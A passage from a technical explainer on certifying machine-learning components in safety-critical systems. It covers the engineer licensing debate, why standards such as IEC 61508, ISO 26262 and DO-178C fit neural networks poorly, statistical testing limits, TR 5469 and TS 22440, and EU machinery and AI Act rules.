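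Knight and Leveson (2002), the chairs of an ACM task force on safety-critical software, stated the objections most fully in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* Some of their objections were practical. Candidates would have to pass a general engineering examination with questions on fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which would take time away from computer science. Licensing examinations typically took three years to update and used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had sued over subjective marking.

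Other objections would have held even with a perfect examination:

- Almost everyone who writes safety-critical software works for a company or the government and would be exempt.
- Experts did not agree on what a safety-critical software engineer needs to know. A committee was trying to write down the essentials of software engineering, but had left out the special knowledge that safety-critical systems require.
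- A US licence usually covers engineering as a whole, and engineers judge for themselves which branches they are competent in. A licensed bridge engineer could approve flight software and face discipline only afterwards.

Knight and Leveson also warned that licences would expose software engineers to malpractice suits, which courts had been rejecting partly because the profession had no licences. Juries and insurers might then define good practice. Knight and Leveson saw this liability as a drawback, though an injured patient might see it as the main benefit of licensing.

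David Parnas, a computer scientist and licensed Canadian engineer, was the best-known advocate of licensing. He argued that software had replaced mechanical parts in aircraft, factories and medical devices, and that the public could judge its makers no better than it could judge doctors. He also argued that many failures came from ignoring simple design principles that competent people already accepted. If that is right, even an examination of minimum competence could prevent some of them. The main disagreement was over whether anyone could yet write down enough of what a competent person should know, which ACM doubted.

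A licensing examination could test whether engineers who build learned components know how to avoid basic, well-understood mistakes, such as letting test images leak into the training data. But machine learning methods change much faster than a three-year examination cycle, and experts still disagree about how much testing is enough.

Parnas still supports licensing. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, notes that law, medicine and traditional engineering each have an authority that certifies practitioners and disciplines bad ones. They also have laws that reserve certain work for licensed people, which Parnas calls demand-side legislation. The point about legislation comes close to Knight and Leveson's first objection, since a licence changes little if nobody has to hold one.

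The US Professional Engineer (PE) examination in software engineering attracted few candidates. NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), and candidates first sat it in 2013. The first five sittings had 81 candidates in total, about 16 each, and only 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES, which ran the examination, reviews any that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 it decided to end this one after April 2019.

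IEEE-USA, one of the developers, blamed the general engineering examination, for which many good software engineers had the wrong background. That was probably part of the reason, but most of them also didn't need a licence, because their employers' exemption already let them do the work. A software engineer who wants a licence can still take the computer engineering examination, which includes some questions on embedded software.

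### Canada and the title "software engineer"

Canadian regulators have long licensed software engineers. Ontario alone had licensed about 300 by 2002, although most had trained in other branches of engineering and few in computer science. The regulators also control who may use the word "engineer" in a job title, which led to a public dispute in Alberta.

In 2022 more than 30 technology companies asked Alberta to relax its rules so that they could recruit people as "software engineers", a title the industry uses worldwide. APEGA, the province's regulator, went to court to stop two companies, Jobber and the photo agency iStock, from giving unlicensed employees that title, and lost in November 2023. The judge found no clear breach of the law that might harm the public and so justify an injunction, as Global News' *Engineers Canada urges Alberta to reconsider change to rules around 'engineer'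 title* (2023) reported. The court also held that the employees were not practising engineering, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *Software Engineer an Industry Norm or a Professional Designation*.

Alberta's government had already introduced a bill to let people use the title without a licence, despite joint objections from Canada's engineering regulators. The law took effect in December 2023 and allows the minister to extend the exception to related technology job titles. APEGA appealed against the judgment, but the appeal court held that the new law had made the case moot. APEGA (2024) took some comfort from the appeal court's view that parts of the original ruling were not essential to the decision and so set no precedent.

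The new law changed what people may call themselves but not the rules on practice. Anyone who practises engineering in the technology industry still needs a licence, and a company providing engineering services still needs a permit, as APEGA's registrar stressed in Nagendran (2023), *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act*. So an Alberta developer who trains a model to control a gas compressor may use the title but might still need a licence for the work. The case did not settle this, because Jobber and iStock do not make safety-critical systems. If training such a model counts as engineering, Alberta's rules are much stricter than those of Texas.

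### Who checks the work instead?

In aviation, the closest thing to a licensed engineer is a *designated engineering representative*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, appoints qualified private engineers to this role, which does not require a state licence. They examine technical data on the FAA's behalf and decide whether the data comply with its rules. Many work for the manufacturer whose data they examine. Those with authority over software review development plans, requirements and test records.

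A representative can refuse to approve the data. The manufacturer can then fix the problem or take its case to the FAA, but it cannot overrule the refusal itself. The FAA can end the appointment of a representative who approves bad work. Large manufacturers often hold the delegated authority as a company and have their own employees exercise it, which makes their independence harder to protect. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress gave the FAA more control over the choice of these employees and made it illegal for their supervisors to interfere with their work.

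Individual functional safety certificates give their holders much less power than a licence would. Private bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and exida award them to engineers who have some relevant experience and pass an examination on IEC 61508 or a similar standard. Employers use the certificates as evidence of competence, which the standards require. The holder has no authority to stop a product, and an engineer who loses the certificate can keep working.

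Both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 call for an independent assessor from outside the development team to examine the evidence that a particular system is safe. The assessor must be more independent at higher integrity levels, and for a function rated ASIL D must come from outside the department that developed it. The assessor can recommend rejection, but within a car company management normally makes the final decision on release. An outside certification body has more power because it can withhold its certificate, and a customer may refuse to buy the part without one.

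AI-specific credentials have started to appear. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* programme certifies individuals and organisations against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A developer could meet all four criteria and still know little about how often a pedestrian detector misses people in the rain. The programme is voluntary, and certification gives an individual no legal power to block a release.

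Some software engineers would like that power to come from professional custom. *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* (Warden, 2026) proposes a voluntary accreditation scheme, possibly run by ACM, and a norm that every software project has a single owner who can veto decisions that affect safety. Warden would usually give this role to the technical lead and cites experience at Apple as evidence that single ownership works. Unlike a designated engineering representative's refusal, which the FAA backs, a technical lead's veto would hold only while the employer chose to respect it.

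## Why do established safety standards not fit machine learning?

Under the main safety standards, engineers write down what safety-critical software must do and then show that the code does it. IEC 61508 for industrial equipment, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that American and European regulators accept, all work this way. Certification bodies' assessors and designated engineering representatives examine the resulting evidence, but much of it is missing for a neural network, such as the one in a modern pedestrian detector.

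### From hazard to code

Suppose a warehouse has a gate between a walkway and an aisle used by automated forklifts, and the forklifts must stop when the gate is open. Under all three standards, engineers go through roughly the same steps:

1. They list the hazards, such as a forklift hitting someone who has walked into the aisle.
2. They give the stopping function an integrity level.
3. They write requirements in increasing detail, down to something like "when the gate switch opens, cut drive power within 200 milliseconds".
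4. They write the code and record which parts of it meet which requirement.
5. They verify the result by reviewing the code against the requirements and testing it.

Tracing requirements to code in step 4 exposes missing functions, and tracing code back to requirements exposes code that might do something nobody intended.

Assessors look at the records as well as the product. Those using the 61508 Association's industry guide, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), check that every software safety requirement has a validation case. They also check that the design is modular, that people other than its developers can understand it, and that the safety-related parts are as simple as practicable.

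### The same steps for a neural network

Now suppose the warehouse replaces the gate switch with a camera and a network that detects people in the aisle.

The first two steps barely change. Braband and Schäbe point out in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that hazard analysis treats a control system as a black box, so engineers can set the integrity level without examining what is inside it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki add in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) that faults in a network show up as a wrong output for some input, which engineers already know how to analyse. But they found one gap in ISO 26262's definition of a hazard. A driver may stop paying attention because an automated steering system seems more capable than it is, and the definition doesn't cover this because nothing has malfunctioned.

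Requirements are harder to specify for machine learning components. "Detect any person in the aisle" is a good top-level requirement, but nobody can refine it into rules about pixels. Salay and colleagues suggest that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people recognise categories such as pedestrians partly from examples. Engineers can still write partial specifications. If no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, for example, the system can discard taller detections. Engineers can also specify the training data, such as how many images should show people crouching or carrying boxes. But unlike a specification, a data set doesn't cover inputs that nobody collected. Dangerous cases are often rare, so even a representative data set may contain few of them.

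Tracing requirements to the parts that implement them fails almost completely for the network. An engineer can point to the line of the gate program that reads the switch, but not to a particular weight that handles crouching people, because millions of weights jointly produce each answer. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, therefore see little prospect of linking requirements directly to weights. Researchers can sometimes work out what a part of a network responds to, but the explanation may no longer apply after retraining, because slightly different data may produce very different weights that behave much the same.

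Verification loses one of its main checks, *structural coverage*, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Under DO-178C, the tests must reach every statement at DAL C and every outcome of every decision at DAL B, with a stricter condition at DAL A. If no test reaches the gate program's branch for a broken switch, the coverage report shows the gap. Engineers then add a test, write the missing requirement or delete the code.

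The code that runs a neural network is mostly a loop that multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results. One image of an empty aisle runs nearly all of this code. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% code coverage. The network's behaviour depends on the values of the weights, which a coverage tool doesn't examine.

This matters more at higher integrity levels. IEC 61508 includes an informal scale of rigour, which the 61508 Association reproduces. Field trials and black-box tests based on judgement are at the bottom, tests with coverage metrics in the middle, and formal proof at the top. SIL 3 calls for the middle level where it is available. An agreed error rate on a test set is at least an objective criterion, so a developer could argue that it meets the middle level, but the usual coverage figure would not support that argument.

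### How much of the standards still applies?

Salay and colleagues counted how many of the 75 techniques in the software part of ISO 26262's first edition (2011) would work for a learned component. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside individual components and connect these with ordinary code. That left 34 techniques for individual components, which they sorted by whether they work unchanged, need adapting or don't apply to a learned component.

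Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the software techniques they assessed in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, don't apply to machine learning. For example, a rule against using the same variable name twice has no equivalent in a neural network. Other techniques, such as code walk-throughs, need adapting. Testing at boundary values works unchanged because the tester doesn't need to know how the component works inside. Salay and colleagues also advised against using a single network for everything from camera to steering, since assessors would then have no separate components to examine.

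The 40% figure is only a rough measure of lost safety, because the rule on variable names counts as much as a method for finding dangerous errors. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) made a more informative calculation in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. For each of two problems, having no specification and having an implementation that people cannot interpret, they calculated the share of methods that would still work, counting a highly recommended method twice as heavily as a recommended one.

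| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. These results describe the standard as it stood then, and later road vehicle standards deal with learned components directly.

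Aviation experts reached a similar conclusion about their own standards. In April 2021, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE published a statement of concerns (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) describes it as a review of whether existing aerospace software, hardware and system standards are compatible with typical machine learning development.

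The committee later summarised the gap in SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Existing standards rely on people designing software that others can understand and audit, with source code that traces to functional requirements. People cannot directly understand the complex design of a trained model, and its low-level details do not trace directly to what the aircraft needs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee also questioned whether training data would be sufficient, and said that unintended behaviour is hard to predict and that a component with only statistical performance figures is hard to connect to conventional deterministic systems. The committee, to which both manufacturers and regulators contribute, concluded that traditional methods were not enough on their own.

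### What IEC 61508 advises about AI

People often cite IEC 61508 as forbidding AI. In a draft of part 3, IEC (1997) listed "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" as row 5 of the table of software architecture techniques. The draft makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it "NR" (not recommended) at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Braband and Schäbe report the same advice for SIL 2 to 4 in the standard, and *AI at work* (2021) confirms the neutral entry at SIL 1.

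The standard allows a developer to use a technique marked "NR" if the developer explains the reasons during safety planning and the assessor agrees. Sovrano and Masetti's conclusion in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures is therefore formally too strong. However, the properties they list as at risk include correctness against the specification, predictability and testability, so a developer would still have to address all the problems above.

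The entry also covers only fault correction, meaning software that decides how to respond when something goes wrong in the control system. Dynamic reconfiguration, in the next row, has the same ratings. A network that detects people in an aisle is performing the system's ordinary function, so it isn't reacting to a fault, as Braband and Schäbe argue. Elsewhere, IEC 61508 describes AI as very efficient for handling faults because engineers might derive its rules "directly from the specifications". That sounds like a rule-based expert system, the kind of AI that industry knew in the 1990s, which is almost the opposite of a learned component.

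The entry in row 5 therefore gives little guidance on whether a pedestrian detector is acceptable. The general requirements on specification, design and verification are a bigger obstacle and would apply even without it. For example, Sovrano and Masetti thought ISO 26262 permitted AI because it didn't mention AI, but much of the standard's software part was unusable for a neural network anyway. The draft third edition of IEC 61508-3 covers AI explicitly, according to its scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*.

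### Can testing make up for the missing evidence?

Developers who cannot trace or review a network might try to show that it is safe by running it for long enough without a failure. How much testing they need depends on the target failure rate. IEC 61508 sets a band of dangerous failures per hour for each SIL when a function is in frequent or continuous use. The bands apply to the whole safety function, and engineers normally use them for random hardware failures. Other industries use similar figures. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) roughly equates ASIL D with $10^{-8}$ failures per hour and DAL A with $10^{-9}$.

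Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure probability of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. The same formula applies to hours, with $p$ as the failure rate per hour. The table lists the failure-free operation testers would need to show that a system just meets each SIL.

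| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Showing that a failure rate is below $10^{-9}$ per hour, the strict end of SIL 4, takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A million cars driven for an hour a day would need just over eight years to reach that total, and they would already be on sale. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and fixing the fault would produce new software with no operating record.

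Testing is more practical for functions that a plant needs at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. IEC 61508 limits the probability that such a function fails when needed. At SIL 4 the upper limit is 1 in 10,000, which 30,000 realistic and independent trials could demonstrate. This limit doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector, which works continuously.

IEC 61508 allows developers to argue that existing software is proven in use. Under the 61508 Association's guide, an assessor checks the operating hours, the fault history and whether the new use resembles the old one. Developers can combine hours from different versions only if they justify doing so quantitatively. Braband and Schäbe give a minimum of 300 million failure-free hours for SIL 4, as in the table, and say that companies find it hard to accumulate that many.

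The difficulty of establishing software reliability by testing is older than modern machine learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Ricky Butler and George Finelli, 1993) showed that testing ordinary software to the failure rates required of life-critical systems would take impossibly long. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion from how little a failure-free record predicts. If a program has run for $t$ hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another $s$ hours without failing is roughly $t/(t+s)$. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand.

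Safety standards for ordinary software rely on careful development, but the argument that a neural network is safe has to rely more on testing.

### Correlated tests and changing conditions

The $3/p$ formula is also too optimistic for most learned components, because their test cases are not independent. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, contrasts AI models' typical accuracy of 80–99% with the failure rates that SILs require. However, accuracy is measured per input, while a SIL band is per hour. A detector that gets 99% of frames right at 30 frames per second makes more than 1,000 mistakes an hour, but a missed person may not matter if the detector finds them in the next frame. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of missing a person in ten consecutive frames would be $0.01^{10}$, or 1 in $10^{20}$.

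But neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the detector misses someone because a dark coat blends into the background, it will probably miss that person in the next frame too. This affects the test results as well as the danger. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent cases that a clustered sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of cases, $m$ is the number in each group, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a developer tests 100 frames from each of 1,000 video clips, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The 100,000 frames provide about as much information as 2,000 independent frames. If the detector makes no mistakes, the developer can rule out a failure probability above roughly 1 in 660 per frame, whereas the simple formula gives 1 in 33,000.

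Adding a second detector doesn't remove the problem. Salay and colleagues sensibly recommend redundant detectors with different models and training data, so that a disagreement can reveal an error. But two detectors that each fail once in 10,000 cases will fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent, and both may miss the same person in the same fog. Butler and Finelli made this objection to running several independently written programs side by side. Engineers could establish how often the programs fail together only by testing the combination, which takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program.

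A change in input data can also undo a good test result. Suppose a detector fails at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour in dry weather and $10^{-5}$ per hour in snow. A test with no snow would put it at the edge of SIL 4. If the vehicle then spends just 1% of its time in snow, the overall rate is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-5} \approx 10^{-7},$$

which is a hundred times worse and only about good enough for SIL 2. Longer testing in dry weather would never reveal this. Ordinary programs can also meet conditions that their testers left out, but reviewers can sometimes spot the omission in the requirements. With a network, developers may not know which feature of the images matters until it changes.

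Braband and Schäbe propose giving a neural network a share of the failures that an integrity level permits and having assessors analyse its mathematical model as well as its test record. This would put the network's errors on the same scale as hardware failures, but somebody must still estimate how often it fails. Their example, which they call academic, is a system that sorts objects by a single measurement with a known type of distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of all the images that a forklift's camera might see.

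### Is a trained network just ordinary software?

The aviation committee's 2025 presentation responds to some of these concerns. It says a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The model's weights normally stay fixed, so the same image gives the same answer each time, provided the computer does the arithmetic the same way.

A fixed network's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", as Bezzecchi and colleagues put it. Engineers can put the weights under version control, replay a failure, and check that the computer in the aircraft gives the same answers as the one used for training. Chance enters through the inputs, although people often describe the AI system itself as behaving randomly, as Braband and Schäbe do. Ordinary software with a bug is similar, since it fails when the wrong input happens to arrive.

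However, engineers can infer little about the next image from getting the same answer twice. If the gate program stops a forklift at 5 and 10 kilometres per hour, an engineer can read the code and see why it should also stop one at 7. A network that detects a person in two similar images may miss the person in a third, and nobody can rule this out by reading the weights.

"Correct" also has an unusual meaning here, because a detector nearly always makes some mistakes. The committee's approach sets performance thresholds and acceptable error levels, so someone has to show statistically that the detector meets them. The draft standard in the same presentation covered only DAL C and below, so the committee evidently didn't think that calling a model software justified using it at the two strictest levels.

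People also write incomplete specifications for ordinary software. For example, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software broadly did what its requirements specified, but those requirements allowed a single faulty sensor to trigger repeated commands that pushed the nose down. Salay and Czarnecki accept that ordinary programs have an error rate too. If approval required a complete specification, hardly any complex software would pass.

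Engineers can usually repair an incomplete specification for ordinary code once they find the gap. For the 737 MAX, Boeing could add a requirement to compare two sensors, change the relevant code and trace the effects. If a pedestrian detector misses someone pushing a bicycle, its developer can add similar images and retrain it. But retraining may change any of the weights, and the developer still has no rule that covers all people with bicycles.

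The comparison with ordinary software works best when a network replaces something that engineers have already specified. Collins Aerospace, for example, used a small network instead of a slow algorithm to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. Engineers can treat that algorithm as the specification and compare its answers with the network's on as many inputs as they like. No such algorithm exists for detecting people in an aisle, so engineers must rely on human labels for the images they happened to collect.

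## How is IEC 61508 being adapted for industrial systems?

IEC 61508 has no method for a neural network that detects people in an aisle. Two committees, one for AI and one for functional safety, are trying to develop one. The first result was ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has since adopted as an Indian standard. The report helps engineers decide whether existing standards are enough for a particular use of AI, and describes designs that limit the harm when the AI is wrong.

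### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies AI by what it does in the system and by how well existing standards can deal with it. The *usage level* describes what it does:

- **A1:** The AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically.
- **A2:** The AI is part of a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions. It might only run diagnostics, for example.
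- **B1 and B2:** Engineers use AI only while developing the safety-related system. The level is B1 if the function they develop can make automated decisions and B2 if it can't.
- **C:** The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** The AI is outside the safety function, and engineers have separated the two well enough that it has no effect.

The *technology class* describes how fully existing functional safety standards cover the AI. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI using those standards. In Class II, the standards cover only part of the work, but developers can find other methods for the rest. In Class III, there are no known methods for the rest.

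| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards suffice | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No known route |
| D | Existing standards suffice | Existing standards suffice | Existing standards suffice |

One component can contain parts in different classes. The code libraries that run a neural network are ordinary software and belong in Class I, while the trained model is usually in Class II or III. A simple learned model can also be in Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training. At every level except D, the AI may learn only during development.

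For a Class II component, developers work out the extra requirements in three stages: collecting the data, training the model and running it. At each stage they list the properties they need, such as robustness to small changes in the image, then choose methods for achieving them and criteria for accepting the results.

In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, two experts from Germany's occupational safety institute criticised a draft of this scheme. They objected that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is, and that the classes depend only on compliance with standards, not on the features of the technology. The first objection is less serious, because engineers still set a SIL separately. The second is harder to answer, because whether a network belongs in Class II or Class III depends on whether the available methods are good enough, and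 two assessors could reasonably disagree about that.

### Classifying a pump and a robot

Suppose a neural network adjusts a pump's speed to save electricity, and a separate pressure switch shuts the pump down if the pressure gets too high. TR 5469 doesn't include this example, but its definitions put the network at level C or D. The network is at level D only if it cannot affect the shutdown in any way. If the network and the shutdown program run on the same computer, for instance, engineers must stop the network from using up memory that the shutdown program needs.

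The network belongs at level C if it can change how often the plant needs the shutdown. For example, it might keep the pump close to its pressure limit because the pump is most efficient there. If the shutdown fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the plant needs it once a year, engineers can expect one dangerous failure in 1,000 years. If the network raises the demand to once a month, they can expect one in about 83 years, even though the shutdown system has not changed.

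In TR 5469's robot example, cameras on a driverless warehouse truck send images to a neural network, which estimates how far away everything is. Ordinary software turns these distances into a 3D view and stops the motor if anything is too close. The network is at level A1 because no human decides whether the truck stops. The committee put the network in Class II, so it needs extra requirements, but developers can validate everything else under existing standards.

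Those extra requirements include a definition of a correct output, independently reviewed test results and a preset rule for when to stop testing. The example gives no acceptable error rate or number of images. Elsewhere in the report, the committee advises deriving the size of the test set from the target failure rate, which for a high SIL would again require impossibly long tests.

Engineers can sometimes lower the level by changing the design. Many warehouse trucks already have a certified laser scanner that stops them when something enters a flat zone near the floor, but the scanner can miss a load that sticks out at head height. A camera network that also looks for overhanging loads is at level C if the scanner provides all the protection the risk assessment requires, because the network's failure then isn't critical. The network is at level A1 if the risk assessment relies on it to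 find those loads.

Designers have an incentive to claim level D, and the claim can be debatable. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. The system estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so operators can act before it reaches a flammable concentration. An independent, conventional emergency shutdown triggers at that concentration regardless of the forecast.

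Flehmig and colleagues put the AI at level D because of this independence. But the forecast is meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469 gives an AI technique that changes the demand on a safety system as an example of level C. At level C, a Class II model would have to meet extra requirements and could not keep learning in service.

### Building protection around the AI

Under TR 5469, designing a system that stays safe when the AI fails is better than only improving the AI. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarises the three designs in the draft as backup, supervision and redundancy. Engineers can use them alone or together.

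A monitor can watch the AI and, when it detects a problem, hand control to a simpler backup, such as a conventional controller or a switch that cuts the power. The monitor can check whether the inputs resemble the training data or whether the outputs are plausible. It shouldn't rely only on the network's confidence scores, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. It must also act in time. A truck moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so a monitor that detects a mistake when a person is 1 metre away is too late.

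Supervision restricts what the AI can do. For the pump, ordinary code could keep the speed $u$ within fixed limits, whatever speed $u_{\text{AI}}$ the network requests:

$$u = \min(\max(u_{\text{AI}}, u_{\min}), u_{\max})$$

An assessor can check fixed limits on what a neural network may do without understanding the network. If the limits are too tight, the network has so little freedom that it is hardly worth installing. Fixed limits are also too crude for a machine that takes time to respond. Control engineers can instead calculate a set of conditions from which a conventional controller can always keep the machine safe, and let the network act freely only within those conditions.

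Supervision suits the pump because a gauge can measure the pressure. It is much less useful for detecting people, since no simple limit can show whether the answer "nobody is there" is correct. The developer of a person detector therefore relies more on redundancy, in which the system combines the answers of several networks.

Networks trained on similar data may fail together because the data have the same gaps and labelling mistakes. If none of the images show anyone lying on the floor, all the networks may miss someone who is. Suppose three networks each miss 1 person in 100, and the truck stops if any of them detects someone. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same person once in a million cases. But if a tenth of each network's misses come from a gap that all three share, they fail together about once in 1,000 cases. Adding more networks with the same gap would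 not bring the rate below that.

TR 5469 lists using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors as ways to reduce shared failures. Of these, different sensors probably help most with gaps that nobody has noticed. Two teams may collect images in similar warehouses and overlook the same situation, while a laser scanner doesn't need training images. Developers can also use simulation to argue that redundant networks have no common cause of failure, but only for the conditions they thought to simulate.

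These designs don't cover every use of AI in control. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) considers adaptive control, in which a neural network helps to steer a machine. NASA tested it on a modified F-15 as a way for the pilot to keep control of a damaged aircraft. Ladkin argues that TR 5469 doesn't fit such systems because it separates a model that holds knowledge from an ordinary algorithm that queries it. The published text differs from the wording Ladkin quotes. It describes a model that calculates its output from trained parameters, and a neural controller fits that description. But TR 5469 still doesn't accommodate a controller that keeps learning while it steers, because it permits such learning only at level D.

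### From guidance to requirements

Anyone who claims to follow a standard must meet its *normative* clauses, while its *informative* clauses are guidance. TR 5469 is entirely informative, so an assessor cannot reject a product merely for departing from it. Ladkin notes that courts pay less attention to the distinction and treat both kinds of clause as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

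The committees are now turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440. A technical specification can contain requirements, but it needs less agreement than a full international standard and suits a subject that is still developing. ISO/IEC began it as a single document and has since divided it into three parts:

- Part 1 contains the requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, developers are to use it together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their product.
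- Part 2 contains guidance, including on how security threats can affect safety, as BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* explains.
- Part 3 contains examples of application.

All three parts cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI used to design safety functions. For example, if part 1 required developers to define acceptance criteria before testing, an assessor could reject a product whose developer had not. Part 2 might then explain how to choose the criteria, but a developer with a good reason could choose them differently.

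The comment period on part 3's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October 2026. The committees have to resolve the comments and put a final draft to a vote before they can publish the specification.

Kindermann (2025) works on TS 22440 and heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann complained of people who put data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour". The TS 22440 group wanted to ask AI developers for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works. Developers can meet the first two demands with ordinary engineering discipline, but proof is much harder for a network at level A1.

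The next edition of IEC 61508 is also likely to address AI. In 2022 the German experts writing for KAN reported that the revision then under way did not cover it. The plan has evidently changed, because the draft third edition of the software part includes AI in its scope. The IEC 61508 committee is also helping to write TS 22440, so the new edition could leave much of the detail to that document.

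### How EU law gives the documents force

Manufacturers can choose whether to follow TR 5469 and TS 22440, but they must meet the safety requirements in EU law. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission has listed for a particular law. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Neither TR 5469 nor TS 22440 is a harmonised standard, but a manufacturer could still cite them as evidence that its methods are up to date, and an assessor with no better guidance could use them as a checklist.

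Independent assessment will become compulsory for some learned components on 20 January 2027, when the EU's Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but they must use an independent *notified body* for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and for such systems built into a machine. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and be able to record its safety-related decisions.

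The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A network with fixed weights doesn't evolve after sale, so a manufacturer could argue that the rule doesn't cover the warehouse truck. But the regulation's preamble justifies the rule partly by the opacity of self-evolving components and their dependence on data, which fixed networks share. The rule clearly covers a component that keeps learning, but TR 5469 offers no way to use such a component in a safety function.

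The EU's AI Act also covers safety components, which it defines as components that perform a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. This includes a person detector but not a pump optimiser that cannot cause harm. A safety component is *high-risk* if it belongs to a product that needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in the Act. Its provider must then manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

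In June 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, mainly because the supporting standards were not ready. For AI in products such as lifts and pressure equipment, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. For safety components used to run water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, which are listed separately, they apply from 2 December 2027. Under the political deal behind the change, the duties will not apply directly to machinery, and the Commission will instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

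## How do road vehicle standards treat learned components?

Carmakers have more detailed guidance on learned components than builders of factory machines do, but it is spread over several documents. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, though its software methods fit neural networks poorly. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds methods for the AI components.

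### Three documents for one detector

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. If a chip overheated, or a programmer made a mistake in the code that sends the brake signal, the cause is a malfunction and ISO 26262 applies. If every part worked as designed but the detector couldn't detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, the cause is a *functional insufficiency* and ISO 21448 applies.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that could expose an insufficiency, such as low sun or fog. They test the system in the hazardous situations they know about, then search for others, for example by driving long distances. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function, perhaps by fitting a better camera or disabling the feature at night. The hardest step is estimating how often the car will meet a dangerous situation nobody has thought of.

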